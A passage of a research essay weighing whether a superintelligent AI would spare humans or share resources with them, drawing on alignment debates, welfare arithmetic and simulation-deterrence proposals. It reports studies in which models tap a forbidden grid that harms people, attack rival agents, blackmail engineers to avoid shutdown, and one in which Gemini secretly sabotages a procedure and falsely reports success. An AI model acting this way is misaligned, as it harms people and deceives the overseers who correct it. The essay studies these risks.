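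Others replied that an AI with some kindness would see this coming and avoid it. That would work if the change happened in one large step that the AI could examine beforehand, but it is less reassuring if the AI's ideas change through thousands of small revisions that each seem sensible at the time. Still, Habryka's argument shows only that kindness could disappear in this way. He said he was very unsure where his own ideas about kindness would end up after long reflection, and such uncertainty doesn't support near-certainty that an AI's kindness would end in human deaths.

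### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's second objection is that even if an AI did devote a billionth of its resources to humans, it might do so in a way they would hate. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement, develops this objection. It first argues that alignment is not a single scale. Behaving well 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent good, and having some human values is different from having all of them at low weight. An AI with all of them at low weight might create a small but pleasant future for people, whereas one with nearly all of them at full weight but no liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

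In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of what could go wrong with an AI that wants free people to get what they want. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

| How the AI understands its task | What could happen to humans |
|---|---|
| Grant any wish, within an energy budget | Humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it |
| Separate people, then grant their wishes | Nobody can kill anyone else, but most people ruin their own minds or lives |
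| Satisfy every preference that people seem to have | They get a small habitable world that includes cruelty and revenge |
| Govern by the values of the 2020s | They can never replace rules that they have outgrown |
| Let humanity change, with some guidance | Their descendants become what the AI likes |
| Treat all animals almost equally as people | The AI builds a paradise for nematode worms |
| Digitise people to save matter, then leave them alone | The first uploads to master their virtual world rule it permanently |

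An AI's other preferences could also interfere with its kindness. Many people want to preserve nature but would probably remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to make changes it considered improvements. Soares similarly guessed that people would be more likely to teach a young alien civilisation about friendship than to give the aliens what they already wanted.

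An AI that wanted something like humans is a harder problem than an indifferent one, because needing few resources wouldn't protect real humans. The AI would compare them with an edited version, which might need no more energy or space, and would prefer the edited humans if it liked them even slightly better. For real humans to be safe, it would need to care about the people who already exist, as they are, and not just about having people of a suitable kind.

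Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. When people try to help someone and find that the person hates it, they usually try something else. An AI could notice that people don't want to die without working out what humanity would want after thousands of years of reflection. Another participant observed that not wanting to die is one of the simplest and most deeply rooted human preferences, so almost any attempt to find out what people want should reveal it.

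The supplement's examples partly support this reply. Humanity dies out in the first and may be crowded out by worms in another, but in most of the rest people or their descendants survive in some form, often badly. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against humans flourishing than against their surviving. Some people would find no comfort in this, since a few of these futures might be worse than death.

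Most people also have no wish to improve their neighbours' lives but still would not knock down their houses. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs may pick up this kind of respect for boundaries from human culture. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone, as it would a species of intelligent octopus. The commenter expected this to give humanity perhaps a virtual world in a tiny corner of space, with no prospect of growth. Respect for boundaries could therefore be enough for minimal provision, but it gives an AI no reason to offer humans a meaningful share of resources.

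To leave humans alone, the AI would still have to protect Earth's light and climate. It would also have to decide whether to let people build another superintelligence, and probably have to stop them. All of this would require some idea of what belongs to humans. But even with a crude idea, the AI could leave most people alive and free to run their own affairs, so it would need considerably less precision than the supplement suggests.

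Soares said the exchange had moved him towards thinking that a misaligned AI might warp existing humans in a direction it preferred instead of killing them, but he did not adopt Christiano's view. The top guess in the supplement, written two years later, is still that the hope of a small pleasant future is an illusion, and that AIs will probably not pick up the relevant preference in the first place.

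### What current models value

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have already had the kind of training that Christiano describes, so researchers can test whether it produced any regard for humans.

One approach is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and work out its values from the answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this for different quantities of various goods, such as lives in a particular country. It fits a curve to each good *X*, in which the model's utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity *N*:

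U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The constants *a* and *b* differ between goods. The quantities at which two goods' curves have the same height give an exchange rate, such as the number of lives in one country that the model treats as worth a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in the United States well below both. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

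These priorities are unpleasant, but they are far from indifference. An AI could rank every human below itself and still care more than enough to give up a billionth of its resources. The results are limited, though, because they come from a model's answers to hypothetical questions, and people who answer such questions generously don't always act generously.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests for this gap between words and actions by having ten leading models act as travel agents and checking whether they avoid activities that harm animals. Random choices would have scored 65 per cent. None of the ten models did better, and nine did significantly worse. All ten improved substantially when their instructions described the company as an ethical brand. They also did better on activities whose cruelty had received more publicity. The models had evidently learned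 something about animal welfare, but it had little influence on their choices unless the situation drew attention to it.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested how models behave when they can gain by harming humans. They ran 570 simulations with 11 models. Each simulation contained four copies of the same model, and each copy had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. The copies could draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden electricity grid for ten units at a time. The researchers told them that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that tapping it would directly harm people.

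Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never used the grid, even when they were short of power. Others used it up to 36 times in one simulation, and nearly half of the models used it substantially more when power was scarce. Some models used the grid even in simulations where every copy started with enough power to survive. This is close to how Soares expects an indifferent AI to behave, taking resources it could easily do without. But these were fairly weak models by 2026 standards, and they may have treated the situation as a game whose goal was to collect power.

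Telling an AI that a situation is a game can change how it behaves. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two AI agents run short of energy and either can attack the other to take its supply. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials under the standard instructions, but in only 16.7 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean a fall from five attacks to one. The other four models never attacked. The victim was another AI, not a human, and six trials are too few to establish a precise rate. Even so, such a large change suggests that GPT-4o was responding to the wording at least as much as to any settled view about the other agent.

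Newer models have shown something closer to the kindness Christiano describes, though towards other AIs. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven working environments. In one, a model's jobs filled a shared queue for computing time, and a second AI couldn't start work until the model gave up some of its places. In others, a model could comfort an AI that had received abusive comments, or add protections to an experiment that might distress its subjects. All five models sometimes helped, but how much they helped varied greatly with the situation. Claude, Gemini and GPT supported a struggling AI in 43 per cent of cases when they were its manager, but in only 14 per cent when it was a fellow worker.

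Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another AI when it gave up less by helping, which is consistent with the idea that an AI would be more likely to spare humans if it gave up less by doing so. But it also showed more regard for larger models. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured members of their own model family, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse than others. If a superintelligence had Opus 4.8's preferences, humans would be at a disadvantage because they would be less capable than other AIs and unrelated to it.

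Cassel and colleagues also distinguish between wanting others to have good experiences and wanting them to get what they prefer. The difference matters for Soares's second objection, because an AI that cared only about human experiences might keep everyone contentedly drugged, and one that cared only about preferences might grant ruinous wishes. The researchers could not tell these motives apart in their tests. A model that shares its computing time with another AI appears to care about it, but the model might be trying to spare the other AI frustration or help it reach its goal, or it might have some unrelated reason.

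*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of apparent concern that led an AI to act against the humans in charge. In the simulation, an AI company plans to remove the parts of a model associated with introspection. The AI running the project finds old messages in which it objected on welfare grounds and was overruled. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the procedure had no effect, and then reported that everything had gone well. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Eleven other models together interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, although many openly blocked or altered the work without permission.

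Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had written the AI's earlier objections into the story. Still, Gemini acted on an apparent desire to protect something, overriding people and deceiving them about it. Cassel and colleagues found that the same model showed almost no concern for experimental subjects when it designed experiments on other AIs. This evidence makes it hard to describe Gemini as either caring or uncaring, since its behaviour depended so much on the role it was given.

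### From today's models to a superintelligence

These results might apply to a superintelligence because it may be descended from today's models. If so, it would start with values learned from human writing, not values drawn at random from everything a mind could want. The models are also a second example of minds that sometimes help weaker agents, which partly answers the objection that humans are a single case. They are far from an independent example, because they learned this behaviour from humans. This hardly matters for Christiano's argument, since he expects imitation to be one way AIs become kind.

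If imitation is important, what people write about AI could matter too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in a model's training data can be self-fulfilling, making the model more or less aligned. For example, a model trained on many stories about machines that seize everything might learn to do the same. In one of the paper's test cases, an AI can legitimately ask for more computing power and must choose between requesting as much as possible and requesting only what its task requires.

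None of these experiments can detect a preference as weak as a billionth. Twenty runs can show that a model does something half the time, but a very small motivation might never affect its behaviour in an ordinary test. A better experiment would offer a model a large gain and a way to avoid harming people while still getting nearly all of it. Mohammadi and Yavari's simulations with plentiful power come closest, because a model could protect people and still be certain to survive. Some models harmed people anyway, which counts against those models. Others left the grid alone, but they had been told that using it was forbidden, so they may have been following a rule rather than caring about people.

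A more basic problem is that no model has ever had the power to decide whether humans keep any resources. Yudkowsky points out in his essay that we can't conclude someone doesn't want to do a thing if they have never been able to do it. A person who seems unambitious, for example, has never been offered control of the universe. Similarly, a model might have many reasons to treat people well while they control its training, and some of those reasons would disappear once people no longer had control over it.

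Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Anthropic had seen no such misbehaviour in real use. Gemini's sabotage doesn't fit this pattern, because Gemini voiced suspicions of a test in 12 of its 20 runs and was slightly more likely to deceive the team in those runs. Either way, researchers can't assume that a model would behave the same way with real power as it does in a simulation.

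Developers can also change a model's behaviour quickly. Some models in Anthropic's 2025 study blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this problem, and Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train AIs to care about people, but it also means that a 2026 model's values may not last through the much longer training that would produce a superintelligence, especially if that training rewards something else.

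Finally, an AI that has seized power would probably be less kind than the average model, because the models that care most about people are probably the least likely to take over against their wishes. The AI in charge might still have some kindness, but have taken over because it wanted something else much more. The difference would also be smaller if humans had handed over power gradually, since they would probably have chosen AIs that had treated them well for years. Tests of ordinary commercial models would then be better evidence about the AIs that ended up in charge.

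## Estimating how large a share a well-disposed AI would give

If developers succeed in giving an AI good values, it might be impartial and try to benefit everyone whose welfare matters, or it might serve humans and do what they ask. Either kind of AI would have more than enough resources to keep people alive. It is less clear how much of the cosmic endowment it would give them, because an impartial AI might do far more good by using the same matter for other minds.

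### Why digital minds could gain more from the same matter

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as an upload or a conscious AI. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious. They argue that such a machine could get much more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, and they call such a being a super-beneficiary.

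The simplest reason is that a digital mind needs less upkeep than a person. It needs no food, housing or medicine, and virtual goods can replace most of what people buy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also copy themselves as fast as factories could build computers, so they could soon use all the available energy.

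Another reason is that people did not evolve to be happy. Hunger, boredom and habit limit their pleasures. Evolution may also have made pain more intense than pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer could give a digital mind lasting pleasures as strong as the worst human pains.

The argument also applies if wellbeing is something other than pleasure. If it means getting what one wants, an engineer could build minds whose desires are easy to satisfy. If it means knowledge, friendship or achievement, digital minds could surpass people in those too. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a coincidence if the most efficient mind for producing wellbeing were the size of a human brain.

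Utilitarianism is the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple version would have humans give all their resources to super-beneficiaries and die out once they were no longer useful. They don't recommend this, but an AI that followed the theory strictly would not leave humans even a minimal provision, so humans might not survive even if the AI had good intentions towards everyone.

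### Linear and satiable values

Values are linear if twice the resources are about twice as good, without limit. They are satiable if a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them. People's choices between gambles can help distinguish the two. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* counts one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is as good as the other future for certain. Someone with linear values would be indifferent between one galaxy for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, says that people would much prefer the certain galaxy, so human values appear to be satiable.

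Utilitarian values are usually linear, because a second galaxy full of happy minds adds as much value as the first. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, calculates that on a linear view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide everything: all of it to humans, all of it to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To see why the last might suit both sides, let *h* be the human share. An impartial AI with linear values, ignoring the small amount of wellbeing that humans themselves would add, scores each division as

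V = 1 − h

A simple satiable function for humans is

U = h ÷ (h + k)

where *k* is the share that would leave them half satisfied. Suppose that *k* is one part in 100,000, or 200,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. That would make humans very demanding by present standards.

| Division | Impartial AI, linear values | Humans, satiable values | Humans, linear values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
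| Everything to digital minds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 91% | 0.01% |

Shulman and Bostrom likewise guess that ordinary humans would find the last division at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. This division would give them two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people alive today. Both sides would do far better by agreeing to it in advance than by taking an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

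The figure of 0.01 per cent is only an illustration. An AI that cared about both human satisfaction and digital welfare would choose its own figure. Suppose it gave human satisfaction a weight *w* of 1 per cent and digital welfare the other 99 per cent. It would choose *h* to maximise wU + (1 − w)V, which gives

h = √(wk ÷ (1 − w)) − k

If it took 200,000 galaxies to leave humans half satisfied (*k* = 200,000), they would get about six million, or 0.03 per cent of the total. If it took only one, they would get about 14,000. The share varies roughly with the square root of the weight the AI gives to humans, so cutting that weight a hundredfold would reduce the share only about tenfold.

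The shape of the curve matters more. If satisfaction levelled off faster, following U = 1 − e^(−h/k), an AI with the same 1 per cent weight and *k* at one galaxy would give humans only 19 galaxies. That is about a billionth of the endowment, though still plenty for growth and settlement. These calculations can't show what an AI would do, but they show that it could care sincerely about humans and still give them anything from a billionth to a few ten-thousandths of the endowment.

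Giving humans 0.01 per cent of the reachable galaxies would take a stronger preference than the faint one that might be enough to keep them alive. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a patient AI would lose as much by giving up that share as by delaying its launch by more than half a million years.

### When a small share would not satisfy humans

In the last column of the table, humans also have linear values. The two scores then add up to 100 per cent however the parties divide the galaxies, so one side can gain only what the other loses. An AI that maximised the weighted sum of the scores would give everything to the side whose welfare it weighted more heavily, so humans would get nothing if their weight were 1 per cent.

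Human values might also become more linear as people grow richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that once people have enough of the goods that satisfy them quickly, they may care mostly about goods for which more is always better. People who are easy to satisfy in a bargain today would then be much harder to satisfy once they owned a few galaxies.

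A moral view that is satiable in theory can still be almost linear in practice. *No Easy Eutopia* shows this for views on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. The universe may already contain so many civilisations that anything Earth's descendants add is a tiny part of the total. In that case, the value they add would be almost proportional to the resources they use, so an AI with such a view would want nearly every galaxy it could reach.

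People who care about relative position are hard to satisfy for another reason. Shulman and Bostrom observe that pleasure from status or from power over others is inherently scarce, since not everyone can come first. If half of someone's satisfaction came from living well and the other half from humanity's share of all resources, a 0.01 per cent share would leave them only about half satisfied, however many galaxies it included. People who compare themselves only with other humans would be less affected, because a human galaxy would still have famous artists and winning football teams. But anyone who wanted humanity to remain in charge would lose most of what they wanted.

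### Compromise between value systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this reasoning from humans and digital minds to any groups with different ideas of a good future. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority are utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

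The arrangement works because the groups want different resources. Many people care especially about Earth and the places near it, whereas a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one galaxy to another of the same size. The essay *Stratified Utopia* illustrates this with two parties. One values nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones, and the other has the opposite preference. Each scores 50.5 if they split both kinds of resource evenly, and 100 if each gets all of the kind it prefers.

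The Sun and its planets are a partial exception, because both humans and the AI would want them at the start. But a patient AI would lose little by beginning at another star, so the two could still agree.

Two parties with different linear views have much less to gain from a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that such parties might find a "hybrid good", such as a very blissful and very wise society if one party values bliss and the other wisdom. But if each party wants matter used in one exact way, a mixture will probably be poor by both standards. Parties that seem similar may even gain less from a deal than parties that seem very different. For example, two people who both value worship but follow different gods may find less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist.

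Some values also concern what happens on other people's land. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of someone who sees wild nature as a place of terrible suffering and would object to a forest full of predators even in somebody else's galaxy. The essay's author had no good answer for such cases but thought they were rare. The essay puts the chance of its layered future at about 5 per cent by multiplying rough guesses for four conditions: efficient allocation of resources (75 per cent), comparable influence for ordinary and unusual values (50 per cent), compatible wants (45 per cent) and an arrangement that lasts (30 per cent).

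Threats could also spoil a bargain. Forethought warns that one group might extract resources from another by threatening to create things the other hates, such as animal suffering. On some moral views, much of the value of the future could be destroyed even if only a few threats were carried out. A good AI would need to prevent such threats as well as divide up the galaxies.

Humans may have no bargaining power by then, but a well-disposed AI that was unsure which moral view was right could reach a similar compromise on its own. Shulman and Bostrom think the more plausible response to this uncertainty is to reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if the AI suspects that super-beneficiaries would make better use of them.

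### What an AI that serves humans would do

An AI that simply carried out human wishes might not choose the first division, which gives humans everything, because people disagree about whether they want a human future. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values might be empty of what we care about, with a "worthy successor" view, on which a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Supporters of the second view might ask the AI to give most of space to digital minds.

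Forethought expects that some people would remain basically human, some would enhance their bodies, and others would upload and then change into very different beings. Uploads could hold almost all of humanity's legal share of the universe, leaving very little for people with biological bodies. If everyone started with equal wealth and 1 per cent of people stayed biological, that group would at first own 1 per cent of human wealth.

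Even this group might not use much of what it owned. A person with one body can live in only one place. Someone who owned a distant galaxy might fill it with digital minds out of generosity or curiosity, or exchange it for land near Earth. Biological humans could therefore control far more of the universe than they inhabited. Control is the better measure of whether they have a meaningful share, because it lets them change their minds and expand later.

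### Whether an AI would follow other civilisations' norms

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that an AI might not rely only on its own ethics when deciding how to divide resources. His "cosmic host" is whatever powers have the most influence across all of existence. They could be distant civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or beings running our world as a simulation. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

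These powers might share norms, either because advanced minds tend to reach similar values or because they coordinate by predicting one another's choices. A superintelligence would be better than humans at identifying these norms. It might follow them out of self-interest, if others' treatment of things it cared about depended on how they expected it to behave. It might also follow them for moral reasons. Bostrom compares this to a guest following the rules of a house even when they seem odd.

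The most hopeful part of the proposal for humans is that the norms may let each civilisation use a portion of its resources for its own purposes. An AI could then provide for the people who created it even if it kept most of its territory for wider purposes. But nobody knows how large that portion would be. Bostrom lists several possible ways to divide influence over the norms, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per unit of energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. He says we shouldn't insist on the scheme we like best.

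Such norms might also be bad for humans. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), an earlier draft, argues that powerful individuals and coalitions have more say in forming a group's norms. If most members of the host were AIs with linear values, they might prefer that every galaxy went to digital minds. But Bostrom also thinks the host might welcome a newcomer whose goals were cooperative and easily satisfied. An AI could look after a few billion humans without taking much from anyone.

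The proposal depends on a long chain of claims, which *What can we say about the cosmic host* examines one by one, from the nature of rationality and the prospects for alien life to whether norms could apply to every kind of mind. Nobody has observed the host or learned any of its norms, so we can't say whether an AI that followed them would give humans more or less.

### Whether a small share would be just

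Shulman and Bostrom propose that two minds with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If so, an AI would need a better reason than biology to give biological humans more than it gives equally conscious digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans would be similar to the claims of special status that people once used to defend slavery and other forms of oppression.

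Existing people have a strong reply as long as the digital minds don't exist yet. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, an AI wrongs nobody by not creating a trillion happy minds, but it wrongs existing people if it creates those minds with resources that those people need. A strict version would also imply that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people reject. A weaker version gives more weight to existing people but still counts everyone else.

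The reply is much weaker once the digital minds exist, because they too can then suffer and die. The philosopher Nicholas Agar regards this as a reason not to create beings with greater claims than ours. An AI could instead set the human share first and create digital minds only for the remaining territory, so none would depend on resources already promised to humans.

Consent and home are separate reasons to leave humans a share. Many moral theories forbid taking someone's property merely because another person would benefit more from it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that, under superintelligence, some things might keep their autonomy because they already exist, whether or not they are the best things to create. This is a strong argument for leaving people Earth, where they already live, and perhaps the rest of the Solar System. It is a much weaker argument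 for leaving them distant galaxies, which nobody has visited.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas: that a single digital mind could benefit more than a human, and that a great many digital minds could together benefit more than humanity. Someone who doubts that small benefits to many people can add up to justify killing one person could reject the argument from numbers and still accept that one digital mind with greater needs might have a stronger claim than a human.

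A division that gives humans great wealth could still be unjust if it leaves them with no say. If each person had one vote, digital minds would have an enormous majority and could change the property rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement. They compare the result to societies that protect minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

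Designing minds to consent is questionable, since most people would be uneasy about parents who engineered a child to accept a particular social order. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, and that respect for humans might be a small addition that causes no inner conflict. But consent produced this way could make almost any arrangement look fair, even one that exploits the digital minds. An agreement is easier to defend if those minds have good lives and are free to argue against it.

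The case for minimal provision for humans is much stronger than the case for any particular fraction of the universe. Keeping existing people alive, at home and free from coercion would take so few resources that it is compatible with most moral views. The case for a larger share, whether a few galaxies or a few million, depends more on what humans want to do with them and on how much weight one gives to possible people.

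### A percentage, a fixed amount or an equal share

Promises that at first give humans the same amount can soon diverge. Suppose an AI civilisation has 10,000 stars, eight billion humans and about 80 trillion digital minds. It could promise humans 0.01 per cent of its territory, one particular star, or as much per person as each digital mind receives. At first, each promise gives humanity one star.

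| What changes | 0.01 per cent of territory | A fixed amount | An equal share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 star | 1 star | 1 star |
| Territory and digital population both grow a millionfold | 1 million stars | 1 star | 1 star |
| Only the digital population grows a millionfold | 1 star | 1 star | A millionth of a star |
| Only the human population grows a thousandfold | 1 star | 1 star | About 900 stars |

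Giving every mind an equal share would be unsafe for humans, even though it sounds fairest, because digital minds can multiply quickly. If their number doubled every year while the territory stayed the same, humanity's share would fall within 41 years from a star's whole output to less than the 180 trillion watts that eight billion people need. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with a basic income, which would shrink towards what a digital mind needs and become too small to keep a human alive. Dividing the money according to who would benefit most would be even worse for humans, since the same payment could buy a day of human life or a year of digital life.

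In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom notes that a rule such as "help anyone in need" can work well within a group but have strange consequences once the group meets huge numbers of others who each take few resources to help. One remedy is to limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would require permits or a deposit large enough to support each child. Someone who copied themselves might also have to share one vote among all the copies. If such rules would be fair for humans with these abilities, they could also be fair for digital minds.

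Reserving a fixed amount of resources for humans protects them from growth in the digital population but gives them nothing more as the civilisation expands. Reserving a percentage gives them more as the territory grows, until the civilisation has reached every galaxy it can. After that, the amount is fixed too, and each person's part shrinks if the human population keeps growing.

A percentage also requires a rule about who counts as human. If uploads count, one person could make a billion copies and claim most of humanity's share for them, but if they don't, anyone who uploads gives up their claim. An AI that wanted to protect biological humans without penalising people who upload could reserve Earth and a fraction of the galaxies for those with bodies. It could let each person who uploads take only their own part, to divide among any copies they make.

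## Checking whether anyone else would pay for human survival

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone offered it something it wanted in return. After a takeover, humans could hardly make such an offer themselves, because the AI could take anything they had. They couldn't hold it to an earlier bargain either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since people couldn't punish it. The offer would have to come from someone with resources the AI couldn't seize. A distant alien civilisation might have them, and so might the owners of a computer simulation that the AI was unknowingly living in.

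The AI would have to value what it was offered more than what it gave up by sparing people. A patient AI would mostly give up time, and it would lose about three galaxies if it were delayed by a year.

### Aliens as customers

Soares finds it plausible that an indifferent AI would scan people's brains before killing them and sell the scans to aliens. The buyers might be compassionate, or they might want humans for a zoo. They could pay by turning some of their own matter into whatever the AI wanted, such as paperclips for a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI could keep the scans because it thought such buyers might exist, even if it had not yet received an offer.

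An AI that spared humans in the hope that aliens would pay for it could wait a very long time. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) reasons that expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. Two civilisations spreading towards each other at nearly the speed of light would then take at least 50 million years to meet. An AI that discounted the future by even 0.0012 per cent a year would value a payment that far off at practically nothing.

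A patient AI could also serve these customers by scanning everyone's brains and then killing everyone. The scans would take almost no material to store. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive only if buyers paid more for living people, perhaps because they thought a person revived from a scan was somebody else.

Even then, the AI would be selling humans to strangers, and Soares expects the outcome to be weird rather than nice. He observes that when people imagine rescuing an alien species, they don't first ask whether that species would have rescued them. Humans who survived this way would likewise depend on their buyers' whims and live on whatever territory the buyers gave them.

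### Humans as data and as a character reference

Two writers have addressed open letters to future AIs, giving practical reasons to spare humanity. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, collects about 40 arguments, aimed mainly at a "young AI" that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Chakrabarti (2025), in *epistle to the successor*, revises a similar letter from 2023 and hopes the new version will be included in training data. In both cases the AI would learn of the offer by reading the letter.

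One of their arguments is that keeping humans would benefit the AI itself, because humans are a source of information. Turchin suggests that an AI would want to simulate how other species come to build AIs, to learn what rivals it might meet in space, and humans are its only real example. He adds that exterminating humanity is irreversible, while an AI that spares people can change its mind later. Chakrabarti allows that an AI might be able to resurrect humanity, but he expects this to take a lot of resources, so he too advises it to keep its options open. This is a good reason not to destroy the information. But a scan preserves most of it, and a few thousand living people would probably supply the rest. Delay also causes an irreversible loss, since the three galaxies never come back within reach.

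The other argument concerns trust. Turchin compares the AI to the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in decision theory. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if he expects the man to pay him when they reach town, but once they arrive, the man no longer has a reason to pay. The AI is like the man who has reached town, because humans have already created it. Aliens, rival AIs or the AI's own successors might judge from its treatment of humans whether it returns favours, and offer it better terms if it does.

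Chakrabarti applies this to the AI's own colonies. Because signals can't travel faster than light, distant parts of its civilisation could develop different goals before the AI could correct them. A custom of sparing one's creators might one day protect the AI from these colonies. He also thinks aliens might be able to tell a human population that had survived continuously from a re-created one, perhaps because they had picked up radio signals from Earth.

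For this to work, the aliens would have to find out what happened on Earth millions of years earlier, and their source would be an AI with every reason to make itself look good. They would also have to consider it relevant. They might not, because an AI that crushes the powerless but always honours contracts with its equals could still be a reliable trading partner for them.

### Simulators who reward mercy

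In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a rogue AI from destroying humanity. People would promise that if they ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate worlds in which rogue AIs take power, and would switch off each rogue that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI might then spare people because it couldn't rule out that it was in one of these simulations.

Turchin drops the requirement that humanity succeed, since a friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the tests. He also recommends putting simulations inside simulations, with a random number of levels, so that an AI that broke out of one could never be sure it had reached the real world. He gives a 50 per cent chance that an AI is in a simulation, a 10 per cent chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10 per cent chance that the test is mainly about how it treats its creators:

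0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

So if the AI killed humans, there would be at least a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody would switch it off for doing so. Turchin expects that sparing them would take less than a millionth of its resources, so its expected loss from killing humans is at least 5,000 times its loss from sparing them. His inputs are guesses, though, and his evidence that we live in a simulation is weak. It includes the coincidence that the Sun and Moon look the same size from Earth.

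The calculation also assumes that a simulated AI has as much to lose as a real one. In response to an early version, Donald Hobson objected that an AI might care only about the real world. Such an AI would act as if it were in reality, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. Turchin replies that real aliens might also be watching, or that developers might release only AIs that passed the test.

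Matolcsi's scheme avoids Hobson's objection because the reward is real. If humanity aligns its AI and settles a large part of the universe, he wants some people to simulate societies on the verge of building AI, convincingly enough to fool a newly powerful AI. An AI that takes over in the simulation passes if it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves humans unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It then receives 10 real planets to use as it likes, provided it tortures nobody. An AI that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

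The AI must make this change before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. It may then expand as far as it wants. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that it is in the real universe, because nobody would bother to simulate so much. But by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover. He would give the AI only two planets if it left a small free population, and the same number if it kept people as uploads, as long as they were conscious. He published the scheme mainly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that successful civilisations probably run such tests.

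He lists several ways the scheme could fail. The AI might think of so many other possible simulators with different aims that it ignored them all. It might want something that no decent benefactor could provide. The reward of a few planets is also far too small to stop an AI in the middle of a takeover from destroying a country if that improved its chances of winning the universe. The scheme therefore offers much more to humanity as a whole than to any particular person alive at the time.

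### Payment from worlds where alignment succeeded

Matolcsi regards his scheme as essentially a form of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other does. People in worlds where alignment succeeded give planets to AIs, and in return, AIs in worlds where it failed spare their humans.

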